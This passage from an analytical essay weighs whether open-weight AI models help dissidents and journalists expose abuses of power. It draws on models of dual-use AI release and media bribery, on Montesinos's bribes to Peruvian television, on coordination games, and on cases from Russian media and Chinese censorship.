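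The largest limit on auditing is that it applies only to published models. The software a ministry uses to rank suspects is normally secret. A researcher who finds a bias in DeepSeek-R1 learns nothing about that software unless the ministry built it on that model, and even then she doesn't know how the ministry retrained it or what instructions it gave. Exposing a secret system still takes a leak, a court case or a pattern in who gets arrested. Published weights do protect citizens from a different danger, a hidden loyalty that goes unnoticed for years in a widely used model.

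### Hardware and the lag behind closed models

The models that run on a laptop are far smaller than the best open ones, because all of a model's weights normally have to fit in the computer's fast memory. Hagar and colleagues stored each weight in four bits, or half a byte, so the 14 billion weights of Qwen 3 took up about seven gigabytes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need about 1,400 gigabytes at the same precision, 58 times the memory of their laptop. Anyone may download it, but a citizen at home cannot run it. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

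Some models are in between these sizes. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. A defender could also rent computers in a data centre, but then a company would again know who she is and could cut her off. A university or newspaper abroad could instead run a large model for her. She would have to get her files to them and trust the people there, but she could choose those people, and they could choose a model that does not refuse her work.

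The best open models also lag behind the best closed ones. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. These results come from one evaluator, partly from internal tests, and cover only hacking, so the lag may differ for reading Arabic police files. A laptop user is further behind because she cannot run the leading open models. The gap between her and governments may be even larger if companies or armies have unreleased systems.

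The lag matters little for reading leaked files, because the files don't change as the government's software improves. A model that could pick out the prisoners in a set of transport orders in January can still do it in December. The lag matters more when the defender's model has to work against the ruler's, as in hiding from surveillance or spotting forged documents that a government releases to discredit the real ones. A model half a year behind may be useless for those tasks. The lag can also matter for reading if the ruler has a better model remove the telling details from the ministry's files before anyone copies them.

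The ruler also has more computers. A newsroom that managed to buy 64 accelerators, the recommended minimum for Kimi K3, could run one copy. A government with 64,000, to take an invented figure, could run a thousand. This difference overstates the clerk's disadvantage, because the government needs many of its copies to watch a whole population, while she has only 4,000 pages to get through. Her disadvantage becomes much more serious once the government has a reason to look for her, because a thousand copies could easily check who opened the transport orders in the past year.

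### Access for chosen defenders only

An opponent of release could accept everything so far and still prefer to give powerful models only to a few thousand chosen people. Commey uses a mathematical model to compare this kind of policy with others for dual-use AI models, which are useful for both attack and defence, mainly in computer security. The paper is a theoretical preprint that does not deal with tyranny, and its figures are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data, but the structure of its argument is still useful.

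Commey supposes that a laboratory withholds a model, and that sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders then look for a substitute by stealing weights, copying a hosted model or waiting for a foreign release. Each group obtains one at a random time, at a baseline rate of 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Withholding the model gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when their rate is higher. A state agency with a budget for espionage probably has the higher rate, and a local newspaper can do little to raise its own.

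Releasing the model helps only those who would otherwise have no substitute. On the baseline figures, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have none after a year. Commey assumes that the model is somewhat more useful to an adversary (1.10 units) than to a defender (0.95), so release adds about 0.43 units to the average adversary and 0.47 to the average defender. This small advantage for defenders easily reverses if attackers gain more from the model. The calculation also leaves out opportunists, such as a teenager who would never have found a substitute and so gets the full benefit of release.

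Giving chosen defenders the model first, and everyone else later, creates a useful head start only if the chosen ones have put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which they deploy it, λ the adversaries' rate and τ the length of the head start in years, then

P(useful head start) = [μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

With the baseline values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ = 4), it works 11% of the time, and a longer head start hardly helps because the probability can never exceed one in nine.

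A government that abuses its power often belongs at the extreme of this range. It may have its own model or a contract with the laboratory, in which case it needs no substitute and nobody can get a head start on it. In this case, which Commey considers separately, withholding the model leaves the state as capable as before and only deprives its opponents. Release is better if the yearly gain (the value of better defence plus other benefits, minus the harm from new misuse) exceeds the discount rate times the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. At his discount rate of 0.35, an irreversible loss of 10 units would justify withholding unless release brought a net gain of more than 3.5 units a year. So the risk of a catastrophe can be a good reason to withhold even against a ruler who already has such a model. But anyone who makes that argument has to estimate how large the catastrophe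 is likely to be, and can no longer claim that withholding weakens the ruler.

Commey also assumes that defence improves as more people take part, because newcomers cover software, languages and countries that the first group does not. He gives defenders a reach of 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 when a chosen group goes first and 1.00 after open release. With his other baseline figures, a defender's capability is worth about 1.05, 1.21 and 1.50 units respectively. The last figure falls to about 1.31 if the model has safeguards that sometimes hinder legitimate work. Exposing abuses of power probably depends even more on broad participation, and a list of defenders drawn up in advance would leave out the clerk.

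In Commey's baseline, the best option by a small margin is to give chosen defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then release the model with safeguards. Releasing it with safeguards immediately comes a close second. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, the head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. He warns that these shares are not probabilities, and the share for permanent control ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how wide a range of assumptions he allowed. His analysis therefore can't settle whether to publish. Its most useful result here is that selected access works if the adversary starts with nothing, which is the assumption least likely to hold when the adversary is a government.

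It also leaves open who decides which defenders get access. Commey acknowledges that his account of controlled access omits surveillance, censorship, discriminatory refusals, sudden withdrawal and political capture, except as part of a general cost that he sets to zero in the baseline. These are most of the problem for a lone defender against tyranny. If the laboratory is abusing its power, it will not put people who investigate laboratories on the list. If the government is abusing its power, it can pressure the laboratory, and it would also like to see the list, which names the people most able to expose it. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode to identified responders, with an authorisation for each case and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. This would have suited Hugging Face well, but a dissident would have to tell the provider who she is and what she is investigating,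 which she turned to a local model to avoid.

Giving chosen people the weights would solve some of this, because nobody could cut them off afterwards. But the model would probably leak. If each of 3,000 recipients has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the probability that at least one does is about 95%, by the same formula that made many defenders look promising. Restricting who gets the weights would still keep the model from becoming public for some months, which is perhaps worthwhile. A smaller group would be less likely to leak the model, but easier for a ruler to watch.

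The proposal looks better if institutions in several countries choose the users early. Universities and press organisations abroad could each run their own copy of the model and admit their own users, so that no single government could cut off everyone. That would protect reporters if a government turned bad later, but it would also create more copies that someone could steal. The laboratory would still decide whether those institutions got its best model or an older one.

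## What it costs a ruler to silence every defender

A defender who has proof of an abuse still has to publish it. A ruler can prevent that with money, a threat or an arrest, but he has to stop everyone who has the proof, because any one of them could make it public. How hard this is depends on how many people know and what each of them stands to gain by speaking.

### The price of one outlet's silence

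Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, calculated what a democratic government would have to pay to bribe every news outlet into silence. In their model an incumbent is either good or bad, and voters cannot tell which before the next election. If he is bad, there is some chance that all n outlets obtain proof of it. The outlets cannot invent news. If m of them publish the proof, they split an audience worth a, so each earns a/m from the story and the others earn nothing from it. If even one publishes, every voter learns the truth and the incumbent loses the election.

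Before anyone publishes, the incumbent can privately offer each outlet money to suppress the story. Staying in power is worth r to him. He spends τ dollars for each dollar an outlet receives, and Besley and Prat call τ the transaction cost. It is usually more than 1 because he may have to disguise the bribe as an advertising contract or a favourable law, and he could be prosecuted for it.

The incumbent has to pay each outlet as if it alone had the story, even though each would earn only a/n if they all published. Silence is worthless to him if one outlet breaks it, so he pays only if he expects every outlet to accept. An editor who receives an offer can therefore infer that the others will keep quiet, and that she would have the whole audience to herself if she refused. She will accept nothing less than a, so complete silence costs the incumbent nτa. He can afford that if n is at most r/(τa).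 If n is larger, he pays nobody and the story comes out.

Suppose another term is worth $100 million to a ruler, an exclusive is worth $5 million to a news outlet, and the ruler must spend $2 for every dollar an outlet receives. Silencing each outlet costs him $10 million, so he can buy the silence of ten. If the country has 11 outlets, silencing them all would cost $110 million, which is more than the term is worth, and he gives up. All 11 publish and split the $5 million, so each earns about $450,000 from a story it would have demanded at least $5 million to bury.

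The ruler's silencing capacity, M, is the largest number of informed defenders he can afford to silence. It equals r/τa, rounded down. In the example M is 10, so one informed defender is not enough to expose him, and exposure takes at least M + 1, or 11. If 10,000 people hold an open model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the proof, somebody almost always finds it, but if the ruler can silence nine people, the chance of exposure falls to 54%.

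The value of τ depends largely on who owns the press. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be the easiest to influence and private ones with many shareholders the hardest. Foreign owners may be harder to influence because they need less from the government. In a comparison of 88 countries, heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market and 5.2 years elsewhere. The averages were 10.8 years where a few owners controlled the market and 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn against reading these differences as cause and effect, and a leader who stays for decades also has more time to take over newspapers.

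A government that cannot pay cash can offer access, such as an exclusive interview. That silences the press only if each outlet values an interview shared with every other outlet more than breaking the story alone. An AI company under suspicion could similarly offer early access to its next model. Both favours lose value as the number of outlets grows.

### When some defenders are better than others

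Besley and Prat next let the outlets differ in skill. Each outlet decides how much to spend on investigation, and an abuse then turns out to be easy or hard to detect. An outlet with a skill of 80% detects the easiest 80% of abuses, so stronger outlets also find anything a weaker one finds. The ruler sees how many outlets know, and pays them all if there are M or fewer but none if there are more. He therefore loses office only when the abuse is easy enough for the (M + 1)th-best outlet to detect.

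Suppose a ruler can afford to silence three outlets. The best three each detect 80% of abuses and the fourth detects 20%. If he silences the best three, he falls in 20% of cases. He would still fall in 20% if those three became perfect, because his risk depends on the skill of the fourth.

Skill drops steeply after the third outlet because only the best three expect the ruler's money. They invest as if each were going to have an exclusive, while the fourth expects to publish alongside three others and invests for a quarter of the revenue. If the cost of each extra point of skill rises in proportion to the skill already reached, the fourth ends up with a quarter of their skill. Besley and Prat point out the uncomfortable implication that the prospect of selling silence helps to pay for the best investigative desks.

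Of the four rules, best-shot describes exposure only if M, the number of defenders the ruler can silence, is zero. Otherwise the (M + 1)th largest contribution sets the level of exposure. Giving a better model to the country's leading newspaper therefore does nothing against a ruler who can already silence that newspaper, but an open model might help the fourth, tenth and fiftieth outlets catch up. The result supports releasing models widely rather than to a short list of chosen defenders, and it undermines the claim that one good defender is enough.

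The ranking is too simple, though, because a clerk in the right province may find what the best newsroom in the capital misses. In that case, the number of people with a chance to find it is what matters, as in the calculation with 10,000 holders. M also counts only people the ruler can bribe. If someone would refuse any bribe he can pay, bribery fails however few others know, and she is enough on her own as long as he has no other way to stop her.

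### Montesinos and Peruvian television

Peru has an unusually exact record of what a ruler paid in bribes. Vladimiro Montesinos ran the intelligence service, and much else, under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s. He made the people he bribed sign receipts and contracts, and he had the meetings filmed. The films protected him because anyone who turned against him would be incriminated too, and because Fujimori could not safely dismiss him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes paid to the institutions that were supposed to check the government. The data cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos's main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

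| Whom Montesinos paid | How many he needed | Approximate cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | 17 of 69 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | A majority in the Supreme Court and selected judges below it | $250,000 (a guess from incomplete records) |
| Television channels | Every widely watched one | Over $3 million |

Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month, and Channels 2 and 5 received about $500,000 each. Two smaller channels received share purchases, business deals and favours in court. A typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a typical politician. In return, Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and promised to get his written approval before broadcasting any interview with a candidate. Montesinos kept the only copy of the contract.

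Montesinos could bribe politicians cheaply because he didn't need all of them. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change sides and five more to stay in their parties as informants. The remaining 52 could not outvote the government. More legislators were willing to take bribes than he needed, so few could hold out for a high price. The same was true of the Supreme Court, where he needed only three of the five judges.

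Montesinos had to bribe every popular television channel, because a single one outside the arrangement could broadcast what the others hid. McMillan and Zoido cite Besley and Prat for this point and add that each owner could bargain for a share of what control was worth to Montesinos. In Besley and Prat's model, by contrast, the incumbent pays each outlet no more than it would earn from an exclusive. The owners' wealth is probably part of why they received more than judges did, since a judge's bribe would not have impressed them. But the channels were also heavily in debt, which should have made them cheaper to buy.

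Montesinos left one television channel unbribed: Channel N, a cable news station that the owners of the newspaper El Comercio had launched in 1999. Most Peruvians could not afford its fee, and its audience was in the tens of thousands. Reátegui Marchesi (2012), in *Imágenes de legitimidad*, a thesis on the station, notes that few people outside Lima had cable. Montesinos dismissed the newspaper too, asking on a 1998 tape, "What do I care about El Comercio?" It printed 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people. He may also have been unable to buy the newspaper. One family had controlled it since 1898, it was financially sound, and McMillan and Zoido think its owners may have valued their reputation too highly to sell.

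On 14 September 2000 the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera played one of the films at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, another congressman, to join Fujimori's party. McMillan and Zoido say that nobody knows how the film left Montesinos's office. In the Peruvian Congress's press release *Es paradójico que Montesinos se manifieste sobre obtención de vídeos* (2004), a legislator responded to Montesinos's complaint that somebody had paid a public official $100,000 for it. If Montesinos was right about the payment, the exposure depended on an insider, and no outsider with better tools could have taken that insider's place.

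McMillan and Zoido list two legislators from Olivera's own party among Montesinos's informants. The Los Angeles Times, in *After Fraud, Bribes, Videotapes, Peru Finds Hope in Disclosure*, reported that Montesinos's cameras had caught one of the party's supposed reformers taking money a few months before the party released the film.

Montesinos ordered the channel owners to play the story down and reminded them that they would fall with him. Channel N showed the film repeatedly, and then the other channels began to show it too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that by then too many people had seen or heard about the film for the other channels to ignore it. Besley and Prat's reasoning is consistent with this. Silence is worth buying only while every outlet keeps it. Once one outlet has published, the others lose viewers by holding back without protecting anyone.

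Two days after the broadcast, Fujimori promised new elections in which he would not stand and said he would dismantle the intelligence service. Montesinos fled to Panama later that month. On 20 November, after the opposition won control of Congress, Fujimori faxed his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo. These dates come from *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), a survey by the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press-freedom organisation.

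### Whether cheaper outlets help

Channel N was a new outlet that was cheap to run. According to Reátegui Marchesi, it was Peru's first digital channel, and its young, inexperienced journalists each did their own research, filming, editing and writing. It covered student protests that the large channels ignored. Besley and Prat had this kind of newcomer in mind when they added the cost of starting an outlet to their model.

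Let that cost be c. If the press is free, outlets keep entering until the expected revenue of one more no longer covers c, so the number of outlets is the chance of getting proof times a, divided by c. With the earlier figures and a 50% chance of proof, the market supports five outlets if each costs $500,000 to start. The ruler can afford to bribe ten, so he captures the press. The number of outlets then rises to ten, because every newcomer can expect a bribe of $5 million whenever there is something to hide. If the cost falls to $200,000, the market supports 12, which is more than he can afford to bribe, and the press is free.

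Open models probably lower c. A small team can use them on a laptop to transcribe recordings, sort leaked files and translate documents, work that once took several employees. Models do much less to reduce other costs, such as licences and lawyers, or the years it takes to win readers' trust.

They may also lower a. If AI makes news cheap to produce and readers take it from a chatbot's summary, an exclusive earns less for the outlet that found it. In Besley and Prat's model that does double damage, because a smaller audience supports fewer outlets and also makes each one cheaper to silence. The condition for a free press works out as

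(chance of proof) × τ × a² > r × c

Because a is squared, halving the value of the audience cancels the benefit of cutting the cost of entry to a quarter. So anyone who argues that open models protect the press by making it cheap to start an outlet also needs to show that the new outlets can make a living. This calculation doesn't cover volunteers who publish without hoping for income. A ruler usually can't buy their silence for the price of an exclusive and has to frighten them instead.

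In Trombetta and Rossignoli's model (*The Price of Silence*, 2020), only some voters look for political news. The rest read a single outlet for its sport or gossip and learn about an abuse only if that outlet reports it. A ruler who needs half of the votes can therefore leave a few outlets free and still win. If 40% of voters follow politics, he can leave one outlet in six free.

The free outlet also lowers the price of silencing the others. It already serves the readers who want political news, so a bribed outlet that broke its silence would have to share them and will settle for less. Trombetta and Rossignoli also assume that profits rise faster than readership, as they can when an outlet sells advertising. In one of their simulated cases, power is worth 1 unit to the ruler. By their formula, silence costs 0.96 units with three outlets and 1.28 with five. With six he needs to pay only five,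 and the cost falls to 0.40. So he can afford to control the press when there are three outlets or fewer, cannot when there are four or five, and can again when there are six or more. The cost approaches zero as the number of outlets grows. The result disappears if most voters follow politics, because he then has to silence everyone.

They cite a study of Italian towns in which the arrival of local newspapers raised incumbents' chances of re-election, the opposite of what Besley and Prat would predict. They also note that Montesinos paid the outlets with the largest audiences and ignored small ones, as the ruler in their model would.

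A thousand newsletters that each use an open model might suit a ruler well, since each would have few readers and he could leave most of them alone. Something similar happened in Peru in February 2000, when the newspaper El Comercio accused Fujimori's coalition of forging over a million signatures to get him on the ballot. In Besley and Prat's model, one such story ends a government, but Fujimori ran anyway and took office again in July.

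In September the other channels broke their silence, unlike Trombetta and Rossignoli's bribed outlets, which stay silent whatever the free ones publish. A film of a spy chief handing over cash was easy to show and hard to explain away, though Kouri said the money was a personal loan. Once the story had spread, the large channels gave it an audience that Channel N never had. A small outlet can therefore be enough if what it publishes is striking enough to make larger ones cover it. A carefully documented report on how a ministry ranks suspects may not meet that demanding condition.

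### Threats in place of bribes

Rulers also silence people by threatening them rather than paying them. In Besley and Prat's terms, a threat reduces what an outlet expects to gain by publishing. Suppose an owner would earn $5 million from an exclusive but expects the government to fine him $4 million for it. He will keep quiet for $1 million, which costs the ruler $2 million. In the earlier example, that raises the number of outlets the ruler can silence from 10 to 50. Threats cost the ruler almost nothing when they work, but carrying them out can be expensive.

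Montesinos had to take Channel 2 away from its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born businessman who had become a Peruvian citizen. In 1997 the channel reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents and that Montesinos's income was far above his salary. The Interior Ministry then revoked Ivcher's citizenship. Since the law did not allow foreigners to own a television channel, a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. McMillan and Zoido's collection of receipts includes one for $5,000 from a judge in Ivcher's case.

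On those figures coercion looks thousands of times cheaper, but the comparison leaves out most of the consequences. Noisy demonstrations followed in Lima, Peru's bishops condemned the decision, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution against it. After the Inter-American Court of Human Rights heard the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from the court's jurisdiction. Coercion also didn't end the payments, since the $500,000 a month for Channel 2 went to the owners who replaced Ivcher. They had to be paid because they, too, could have earned an audience by telling the truth.

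The government also tried to take El Comercio from its owners. In March 2000, two weeks after the story about the signatures, prosecutors charged the paper with misusing public funds ten years earlier and sought to give control to shareholders who supported Fujimori. The lead prosecutor dropped the case for lack of evidence, and the last appeal failed on 29 August. The Kouri film appeared 16 days later. If the prosecutors had succeeded, Fujimori's supporters would probably have gained control of Channel N, the only free channel left, as they had of Channel 2.

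The regime could be brutal to individuals. In May 2000 the columnist Fabián Salazar received five videos, apparently of Montesinos meeting the heads of the electoral bodies. Salazar said he phoned his secretary to say he was taking them to foreign election observers, and within ten minutes four men were in his office. They beat him, cut his wrist with a saw to make him name his source, and set the office on fire. Media close to the government disputed this account, but CPJ's sources confirmed that his attackers were probably after the material. If Salazar was right about the videos, he had evidence much like the Kouri film almost four months earlier, and it did not bring the government down.

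International attention gave some protection. Montesinos had paid Channel 9 $50,000 to dismiss two journalists, including Cecilia Valenzuela. By 2000 she was running imediaperu.com, an online news agency that investigated links between the intelligence service and arms traffickers. Cars followed her, her telephones failed, and pro-government tabloids began a smear campaign against her. The harassment stopped about a week into the smear campaign, after international organisations protested. Exile was safer than staying, but critics could still be detained abroad. In June 2000 Polish police held Ivcher at Warsaw airport for about five hours on an Interpol warrant.

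### Monitoring as a way to cut the cost

Montesinos relied on surveillance. He tapped the telephones of enemies and allies, and 25 screens in his office showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places such as Congress, the courts and the presidential palace. He also checked that television owners kept the silence he had paid for, and told one that his staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock and measured how much time each channel gave each side.

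The kind of software newsrooms use to transcribe recordings and sort documents could now do most of the work of checking broadcasts and newsletters. A government could check every one in the country for a small fraction of what Montesinos spent on bribes, though someone would still have to correct the software's mistakes.

The ruler saves more by finding out who has a story before it appears. Besley and Prat assume that the incumbent knows which outlets have proof, reasoning that he can ask to see it before he pays. That works for people who want to sell their silence, but someone who means to publish will hide what she has. Without good intelligence, the ruler has to silence everyone who might know.

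Suppose that ten of 10,000 people with an open model have proof of an abuse, that staying in power is again worth $100 million to the ruler, and that each arrest costs him $100,000 in all. Arresting everybody would cost $1 billion, ten times what power is worth to him. If a $20 million monitoring system identifies the ten, the total falls to $21 million. With that system, he could arrest up to 800 people before the total exceeded $100 million.

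To silence every defender, a ruler has to find all of them. If his surveillance system has an independent 90% chance of detecting each defender, it catches a lone defender 90% of the time but catches everyone in a group of ten only 35% of the time. If the chance is 99%, it catches all ten about 90% of the time. Better monitoring therefore endangers a lone defender first and larger groups later, and the case for having many defenders becomes stronger as surveillance improves.

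Some recent findings suggest how such a system might identify people. Microsoft showed in 2025 that someone watching encrypted traffic can sometimes tell what a user is asking a hosted model about, so a state agency could pick out people who ask about a particular detention centre. In the search for Ukrainian children, face recognition narrowed 40,000 records to three candidates per child, and a police force could use the same method to identify visitors to a newspaper's office. The searchers then had to check each candidate by hand, but a ruler willing to arrest innocent people could skip that step. Neither case involved a security service hunting for reporters' sources, so they show that the parts of such a system exist, but not how well the parts would work together or what they would cost.

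Working offline removes the traffic that Microsoft studied, but it doesn't hide the clerk's visit to an editor or the record of who opened the transport orders. Open weights also help the ruler. A poor government with no AI industry can download a model to read intercepted messages, and no provider can refuse the work or cut off access. In such a state, a ban on open models might hinder surveillance more than it hinders the press, but it would have little effect on the most advanced governments.

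AI does much less to reduce the backlash a ruler faces when he is seen silencing people. Fujimori faced demonstrations and foreign condemnation after taking one broadcaster's channel, and 800 arrests would be news wherever anyone was still free to report them. In a country where nobody is free to report, that restraint is gone, and the ruler's main difficulty is copies of the proof that he can't reach. A reporter in Salazar's position today could send the recordings to editors in three countries before she telephoned anybody. Arresting her afterwards would punish her, but it would no longer keep the story from coming out.

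## How one disclosure leads others to act

Even if newspapers in three countries publish the clerk's transport orders, the detention centre will close only if people with some power over it, such as judges or guards, act on the news. Some of them probably knew about it already and did nothing. What one disclosure can achieve depends on why they did nothing.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

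Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his game, a ruler can abuse one of two groups, both or neither. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group always gives something up by resisting, and the abuse fails only if both resist. A ruler who abuses one group therefore survives if the other stays passive, and he can encourage it to do so by sharing what he takes.

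*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) gives the payoffs for the game. The ruler takes six units from each group he abuses, and half of that is wasted. If he abuses only A, he gives B one of the remaining three units and keeps two. A group that resists loses one unit. The table shows each side's gain or loss compared with no abuse.

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
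|---|---|---|---|
| He abuses A, and neither group resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| He abuses A, and only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| He abuses A, and both resist | No gain | −1 | −1 |
| He abuses both, and neither resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| He abuses both, and both resist | No gain | −1 | −1 |

If the game is played once and the ruler abuses only A, B does better by staying passive whatever A does. A can predict this, so it doesn't resist either. The ruler would gain more by abusing both groups, but he would take a greater risk, because each group would then prefer to resist if it expected the other to.

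If the same ruler and groups meet again and again, Weingast finds that they can reach an outcome with no abuse at all. Suppose the groups understand that if either one ever stays passive, neither will help the other again, and the ruler will abuse both from then on. By resisting today on A's behalf, B gives up 2 units (losing 1 instead of gaining 1) and avoids a loss of 6 in every later round. If δ is the weight B gives to the next round compared with the present one, resisting pays when

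6δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2

or δ ≥ 1/4, so even a fairly short-sighted group would stand by the other. But Cason and Mui point out that a ruler can make threats as well. If B helps A today, he can turn on B tomorrow and offer A the bribe.

In an experiment testing this, 522 students at universities in the United States and Australia played for money. Leaders often punished helpers. In one version, nine leaders met resistance only from the favoured player in the first round and kept up the abuse, and eight of them made that player the next victim. When the software shuffled the players' labels every round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance to abuse of one player rose from 8.4% to 24.8% in the later rounds. AI surveillance would have the opposite effect, since it helps a ruler find out who stood up for whom.

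Private messages also helped. Before deciding, the two players could send each other non-binding messages, hidden from the leader, saying whether they intended to resist. Among strangers who changed partners every round, the rate of abuse fell from 92.5% without messages to 75.3% with them. When both players said they would resist, resistance succeeded between 48% and 70% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. When the favoured player did not say so, it succeeded at most 4% of the time. Laboratory stakes are tiny, and no student risked prison, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

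Every player in the experiment saw what the leader had done, yet they failed to stop the abuse most of the time. A newspaper report of it would have told them nothing new. A disclosure can help in Weingast's game only if it changes something else, such as which group believes it is a victim. In the first ten rounds, leaders who abused both players met successful joint resistance 69% of the time, far more often than leaders who abused only one. So the transport orders may do more to provoke resistance if they show that the police also detain people from the ruler's home region than a longer list of prisoners would from a province that people in the capital don't care about.

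### From private knowledge to common knowledge

People who all know about an abuse may still fail to act because each thinks the others don't know or don't mind. Publication can make the abuse common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others know too.

Suppose ten judges can order the detention centre closed if at least six of them sign, and the police will ruin anyone who signs an order that fails. If an activist sends each judge a copy of the transport orders, each will know the facts but not whether her colleagues received them too. If a newspaper prints the orders on its front page, every judge knows that the other nine have seen them. The judges learn no more about the centre from the newspaper than from the activist's copies, but each has a better idea of what the others are thinking about.

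Let b be what a judge gains by signing an order that succeeds, c what she loses by signing one that fails, and p the probability that at least five of the other nine sign. She signs if p·b is at least (1 − p)·c, which means

p ≥ c / (b + c)

If failure would hurt her nine times as much as success would help her, she needs to be 90% sure of success before she signs. If she thinks each colleague has an independent 50% chance of signing, the chance that at least five sign is 50%, and she stays out. At 60% each, the chance is 73%. At 70% each, it is 90%, and she signs. The newspaper provides none of the six signatures, but a modest change in what she expects of each colleague can reverse her decision, and it may reverse theirs for the same reason.

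A disclosure is less likely to lead others to act when it is unclear whether the ruler has broken a rule. If he cancels an election, everyone can see it. If his software flags people for questioning three times as often in opposition districts as elsewhere, some judges will call it discrimination and others policing, and each will expect the others to disagree. AI may make abuses of this second kind more common, because a biased score is harder to identify as an abuse than a cancelled vote.

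Publicity can also discourage people from acting. Little (2015), in *Communication Technology and Protest*, finds that better communication technology generally increases action against a regime, but that better political information can increase or reduce it depending on the circumstances. A leaked poll that shows the ruler's support at 25% might bring people into the streets, while one that shows 70% may keep his opponents at home because they learn that they are fewer than they had hoped.

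### A television channel and a blogger in Russia

*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) measured how one independent television channel affected an election. In December 1999, NTV was the only national channel in Russia that the government did not control. About three-quarters of the population could receive it, and after allowing for observable differences between places, who could receive it was largely a matter of chance. The economists compared the vote in areas with and without the signal and found that NTV lowered the government party's share by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. Viewers were also more likely to vote for the opposition than their stated intentions a month earlier would predict.

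This is a very large effect for one channel. The government's party, Unity, received about 23% of the national vote. If the estimate holds across the three-quarters of the country that NTV reached, Unity would have received about 30% without NTV's broadcasts. But NTV was a company with hundreds of employees and a wealthy owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, who had his own political allies. Its effect on the vote therefore shows that a single source can matter, but not that a single person can.

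Its viewers could have this effect without coordinating. A voter can change her mind alone and in secret, and her ballot counts whether or not her neighbours change theirs. Changing her mind involves almost no risk or effort, so in the judges' terms, c was close to zero.

The government's supporters soon recovered. Vladimir Putin, whom Unity backed, won the presidency in March 2000. Police arrested Gusinsky that June, and in April 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV. Many of its best-known journalists left. The channel survived, but it no longer gave Russians independent national news.

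Alexei Navalny, a shareholder activist who blogged about theft in state-controlled companies, comes closer to the lone defender. Enikolopov's lecture slides in *Internet and Social Media* (2019) describe some of his work. Navalny reported that the state bank VTB had paid $15 million each for drilling machines that cost $10 million, overpaying by $160 million in all for equipment it was not using. In another case he obtained an internal investigation report, added up the sums scattered through it and arrived at a total of $4 billion stolen. A local model could now help find and add up such sums.

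Enikolopov, Petrova and Sonin (2018), in *Social Media and Corruption*, measured how Navalny's blog posts affected the share prices of the companies he wrote about. Bad news may prompt both a post and a fall in price, so they compared a company's returns just after a post with its returns at other times on the same day. Returns were lower after the posts, and the economists conclude that the posts caused the fall. In the longer run, companies that Navalny wrote about replaced managers more often and had fewer conflicts with minority shareholders. This second result is an association, so it is weaker evidence of the blog's effect.

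Shareholders had a good reason to respond individually, because an investor who learns that managers are stealing does better to sell before others do, and selling shares carries no risk of prison. The state also stood to gain if managers stole less from it. When Navalny's target became the president, individuals no longer had a safe and profitable way to respond on their own, and the state no longer stood to gain from the disclosures.

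In August 2020 someone poisoned Navalny with a nerve agent. He recovered in Germany, and police arrested him when he flew home in January 2021. Two days later his team released a film about a palace on the Black Sea that it said belonged to Putin. The film had more than 100 million views within weeks, far more than any of his posts about drilling machines, and protests followed in cities across the country. FREE Policy Briefs' *Does the Russian Stock Market Care About Navalny?* (2021) records that the organisers suspended the protests after thousands of arrests and police beatings. Navalny was as good at finding and presenting evidence as before, but his new audience could respond only by doing something dangerous together. He died in an Arctic prison in February 2024.

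### What Chinese students read and what censors delete

NTV's viewers came across its news because they were already watching television, but a lone defender who publishes on a blocked website has no such audience. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment with at least 1,400 university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017. Chen and Yang gave a randomly chosen group free tools for getting round the censors and left a comparison group without them. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with the tools to visit foreign news sites. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes such tools, the encouragement consisted mainly of quizzes, worth $2.50 each, that required a visit to the Chinese edition of The New York Times.

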